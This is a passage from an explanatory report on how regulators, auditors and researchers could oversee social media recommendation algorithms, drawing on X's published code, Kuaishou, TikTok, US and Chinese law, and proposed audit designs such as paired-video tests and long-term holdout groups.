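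States can regulate a feed even if the First Amendment protects it. Courts are more tolerant of laws that apply regardless of the content of speech, and New York and California can argue that their laws depend only on the use of personal data. A state order to limit videos about sadness would regulate speech by its subject, which American courts rarely allow. The remedy the European Commission wants from TikTok would therefore be difficult to impose in the United States.

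### Who is liable for a recommendation

A platform that convinces courts its recommendations are its own speech could lose its immunity from lawsuits over them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a choking challenge that appeared in her feed. The judges reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 doesn't protect it, because that law covers only other people's content. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court reached the opposite result, treating recommending as part of publishing users' posts. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

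A company whose feed ranks videos only by user behaviour can say it didn't know what a particular video showed. That defence is much weaker for a company whose model labelled the video "choking challenge" an hour before a child saw it, and a jury could more easily find that the company should have foreseen the harm. The label would also have let the company block the video. A lawyer might advise against creating labels that nobody plans to act on, which would be bad if the labels could have protected children.

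European law tries to remove that incentive. Under the DSA, platforms can lose their protection if they know about illegal content and fail to act, but not merely for looking for it voluntarily and in good faith. This helps less with legal but harmful videos, where the main pressure on platforms comes from the risk assessment rules.

Section 230 would probably protect a platform much less for videos that its own system writes and produces, as Kuaishou's does for advertisements, because those videos have no outside author.

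### China's rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022, so Kuaishou's systems have developed under these rules. Platforms must explain the basic principles and main workings of their recommenders, let people turn off personalised recommendations, and let them select or delete the labels used to target them. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules also forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign against several algorithmic practices, including feeds that keep narrowing, known as "information cocoons".

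Several of these requirements resemble the DSA's, and the right to delete a label goes beyond what most American platforms offer. But under the Chinese rules, platforms must also promote certain content. Their recommenders must uphold "mainstream values" and prominently show content that reflects them, and platforms may not record harmful keywords as a user's interests. A company can follow such orders only if it knows what posts contain, so a model that processes every video makes compliance easier. It would also make it easier for officials to have lawful criticism demoted within minutes of being posted.

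## What outside oversight would need

If officials had a platform bury criticism, the labels its content model gave those posts could be the best evidence of it. An overseer, whether a regulator, an auditor or a university researcher, would need to see those labels and four other things:

1. **The objective and its weights.** With the same content codes, Kuaishou's OneRec gained or lost likes depending on how engineers used the reward model.
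2. **The instructions and labels given to the content model.** In the study of YouTube's sidebar, a few sentences in the prompt decided whether extreme videos moved up or down.
3. **What the system infers about a user's state.** A label or an embedding can reveal an illness that the person never disclosed.
4. **A record of model changes.** In the same YouTube study, two models applied one prompt very differently, so an upgrade can change a feed's values.
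5. **Results from users kept on an older version for a year or more.** The companies' published tests were mostly short and measured engagement.

### How X's published code measures up

X has published more of its recommender than other large platforms, so its code shows how much outsiders can learn from publication alone. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the September 2025 release of X's older codebase. It worked backwards from the finished timeline to the component behind each decision, and noted every point where the code relied on something X had withheld.

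They found 13 of these dead ends in about 615,000 lines of code. X had withheld the ranking models, the prompts behind Grok's labels and the live values of 30 engagement weights, which the public code set to zero. The release also referred to 36 other missing settings, but these belonged to old code that the For You feed no longer used. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use would have reported on mechanisms X had retired.

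In that version, Grok could attach 13 labels to each post, including one for political leaning. According to a comment in the code, that label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the code could also log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each user received. This logging was off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on or how it used the counts.

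X published a rewritten system in January 2026. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI considers it less transparent than it looks. He says earlier versions openly showed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones, but any such preferences are now hidden in a trained model. He also thinks the model has learned that anger keeps people on X. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it because X published neither the training data nor the live model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that neural networks are moving these decisions beyond what even the company's own engineers can understand.

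An overseer can read a hand-written rule but has to test a trained model, for example by giving it two posts that differ in one respect and comparing the scores. X's August release made this partly possible. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker, according to the TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. But without the live model's trained weights, their results may not match what X's users see.

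| What an overseer needs | What X has made public |
|---|---|
| Objective and weights | Weights for the predicted actions |
| Instructions and labels | Names of labels and some rules, but no Grok prompts |
| Inferences about users | Labels that limit an author's reach, shown to that author |
| Record of model changes | Changes to the public code, but not to the live trained model |
| Long-term results | None in the code |

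In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). Even that might not include the trained weights, and it would not include evidence of how the feed affects people.

### Disclosing the objective

The most detailed proposals for disclosure come from a Knight-Georgetown Institute working group that included Narayanan and Stray. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms publish their recommenders' input data and weights, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the feed. A company may track thousands of metrics, but the ones it uses to judge teams show what it rewards its engineers for improving. An auditor would have to check the published metrics, since a company could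 publish one set and use another.

Companies may object that weights are trade secrets. Moehring and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the overall distribution and the quartile each weight falls into, rather than exact numbers. Raw weights are also hard to compare because they depend on units. Where a feed adds up weighted predictions, Moehring and colleagues would first multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal, which measures how much the prediction varies. The table does this for three of X's August weights, using invented standard deviations.

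| Prediction | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| Seconds spent on the post | 0.004 | 10 | 0.040 |

In this example, time spent has the smallest weight but the largest influence. If X measured time in minutes, the weight would rise to 0.24 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.167, but their product would still be 0.040.

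Disclosing only the quartile of each weight can still hide large changes. If the weight on time spent is already in the top quartile, a platform could multiply it by ten and the disclosure would stay the same. An auditor should therefore see the exact weights in confidence, even if the public doesn't.

Some feeds have no weighted sum to publish because a neural network produces the final score. For these, Moehring and colleagues would have the platform disclose how it built the training labels or the reward. Kuaishou, for example, would have to explain how much each action counts towards OneRec's P-Score.

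American law may limit even disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, an appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The working group designed its main proposals with such rulings in mind, and it recommends mandatory reporting of harms to at-risk groups only outside the United States.

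### Checking what the content model detects

A platform could disclose that it uses a post's "tone" without explaining how the model judges tone. Outsiders also can't tell from a label's name how it is applied. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's AI agent Muse that a third party posted online. In those files, a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC and the Associated Press.

An overseer would need the prompt, the definition of each label, and error rates for different groups of authors. Publishing all of this would help spammers avoid the filters. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definitions and error rates but show the prompts and severity cut-offs only to auditors. Authors could then learn what "low quality" means without being told how to evade the label.

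An auditor who has the prompt and the model might still be unable to reproduce a past decision, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, X stored each post's labels and reused them, so an auditor would need those labels too. Bekavac and Mayer also recommend publishing new versions of the code as the live system changes. In 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository they audited had received only two substantive updates since its first release.

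The platform could keep a fixed set of, say, 10,000 posts and have every new content model label them before launch. This would give auditors more information than a log entry such as "upgraded the content model". If a new model marked 300 more left-wing posts as low quality than the old model had, but only 20 more right-wing ones, an auditor could ask why before the change affected anyone's feed.

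### What the system infers about a reader

An overseer that collected everything a platform has inferred about its users would create a new privacy problem. It could begin with the list of labels the system can assign to users, which would show, without identifying anyone, whether the system tries to detect bereavement or illness.

Platforms could also show users their own labels. X's download tool, described in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), covers only labels that might limit people's reach as authors. It doesn't include what X has inferred about them as readers.

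Embeddings have no readable labels, so an auditor would have to test them. For example, the auditor could recruit 500 volunteers with an eating disorder and 500 without one. If a simple program can use their embeddings to tell the two groups apart, the embeddings contain health information, even if the company doesn't classify it that way. The auditor can run the test on the platform's computers and publish only the program's accuracy.

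### Two versions of the same video

No published audit appears to have compared the reach of paired videos that differ only in tone. The methods for one mostly exist already. Suppose a platform says that an angry tone does not by itself help a video spread. An auditor could test this in four steps:

1. A presenter records 200 short scripts on harmless subjects, such as mending a tap, once calmly and once angrily. Each pair has the same words, length, title and cover image.
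2. The auditor sets up pairs of new accounts with the same country, age and history. A coin toss decides which account posts the angry version, and another decides which version goes up first, in case the platform suppresses near-copies.
3. After an hour and again after a week, the auditor compares how many people each version has reached.
4. The auditor also creates matched viewing accounts, trains half of them to linger on angry videos and half on calm ones, and asks the platform for the scores it would give both versions for each account.

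Existing audits show how to run the viewing accounts. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts on videos from left-wing or right-wing channels of similar size, then checked from their recommendations that TikTok had learned each account's leaning. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, used each account only once so that one test couldn't affect the next. Bans need not be a serious obstacle. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports losing only one account, after a fault made it appear to be in the wrong country.

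The auditor should define failure in advance. For example, the platform fails if angry versions reach at least 10% more people, and the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 10%. Suppose they typically reach 30% more, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.8:

margin of error = 1.96 × 0.8 ÷ √200 = 0.11

The logarithm of 1.30 is 0.26, so the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.37, or from 16% to 45% more reach, and the platform fails. With only 20 pairs, the interval would run from about 9% less reach to 85% more. The platform shouldn't be able to call that inconclusive result a pass.

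If angry posts reached more people than other posts, that wouldn't show whether the content model scored them higher or viewers reacted to them more. A difference within the first hour would point towards the content model, but a fast system can learn from viewers within minutes. The model's scores from before anyone has viewed the posts would separate the two explanations much better, but outsiders can't get them without the platform's help.

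This test checks the company's own claim. A law that forbade angry videos from spreading further than calm ones would go well beyond that, because the state would be regulating the tone of speech, including protests. Audit results can soon go out of date, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) also warns, so an auditor would have to repeat the test after major changes.

### Better defaults and feeds run by others

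Moehring and colleagues want platforms to offer at least one feed designed for "long-term value", meaning what people want when they think ahead. A platform could learn this from settings, surveys or predictions of survey answers. The group wants minors to get such a feed by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know what serves them in the long run. Outside the United States, the group recommends the same default for everyone, since few people change their settings.

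The weakness is that each platform would choose its own measure of long-term value. Meta could cite its question about whether a video matches someone's interests, although a video can do that without doing them any good. The working group suggests checking the platforms' measures against independent surveys of regret.

Third-party feeds, which Bluesky already allows, would let another organisation choose what the ranking optimises for. On Instagram or TikTok, the company would have to share hundreds of candidate posts for each user. It would also have to share its content labels, or the outside organisation would have to pay to analyse the posts itself. Ranking on the user's phone could keep the viewing history private.

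People who choose another feed are likely to differ from those who don't, so a fair comparison needs random assignment. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a test platform where researchers can assign feeds at random, using a fixed set of videos. In a small study, people returned to the main feed more often when the suggestions beside a video were varied than when they were similar to it, but they left the platform at about the same rate in both cases. Researchers can use such a platform to test an idea for a feed, but not to learn how Instagram's own model behaves.

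### Keeping some users on an older version

Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms start a new holdout group every year, made up of users who don't receive the changes everyone else gets. Platforms would keep each group for at least 12 months and publish how it compares with other users on retention, survey answers and measures of harm or benefit. Each holdout would include extra people from groups at greater risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users.

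Short tests can miss lasting effects. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the For You algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after users returned to a chronological feed, so researchers who switched the algorithm off for a few weeks could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

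Companies already know how to run long tests. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) found that at least seven platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or more, and Facebook tested changes to notifications for over a year. But companies still usually run short tests and extrapolate.

Keeping an old version of a recommender for comparison is expensive when the system changes every week. If engineers stop retraining the old model, it gets worse as tastes and topics change, and the new model looks better than it is. The company therefore has to keep training the old design on fresh data, and an auditor has to check that it does. If the recommender reads content, the company may also have to run both the old and new content models on every new post.

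Holdouts can also put people at risk by denying them safety changes, as reportedly happened in TikTok's control group. Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give the holdout group changes meant specifically to reduce direct and immediate harm.

One frozen group shows only the combined effect of a year's changes. To separate what a feed knows from what it is trained to achieve, a platform could use four groups:

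| | Engagement objective | Objective based on considered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural data only** | Group A | Group B |
| **Behavioural data and content analysis** | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of content analysis when the goal is engagement, and comparing B with D would show its effect when the goal is closer to users' considered preferences. If people fared worse in C than in A but better in D than in B, the harm would depend on the objective rather than on content analysis alone.

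The effects may be small. In the six-month experiment, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need about 21,500 completed surveys in each group, more than twice the number of people in that whole experiment. Instagram could recruit enough people by inviting less than 0.1% of its daily users, even if only one in ten answered.

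But no holdout would capture every effect. All four groups would see posts from the same creators, who adapt to the feed that most people get.

### Who could do the work

| Task | Who could do it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Check objectives, weights and team goals | Regulators and independent auditors | In the United States, a general right to see them |
| Examine prompts, labels and model changes | Auditors and vetted researchers | An explicit right to code, prompts and stored labels |
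| Test what embeddings reveal | Data protection authorities, with volunteers | An established test |
| Run the paired-video audit | Universities and consumer groups | The platform's scores from before anyone has watched |
| Run year-long holdouts | Platforms, with an outside auditor | A clear legal duty to run them and publish the results |

European regulators are in the strongest position because they can already require large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommenders. Vetted researchers can request data, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Digital Services Act doesn't mention source code, so a platform may contest a request for it.

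American overseers have less to work with. Congress has considered several bills on researcher access and algorithmic transparency, but none of those that Moehring and colleagues reviewed had become law by March 2025. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, but overseers will still lack results from long experiments if no platform runs them.

Most American researchers therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, which Condom-Tibau and colleagues say is rare for experiments. Even Bekavac and Mayer, who work in Switzerland, could audit X only because the company had chosen to publish its code.
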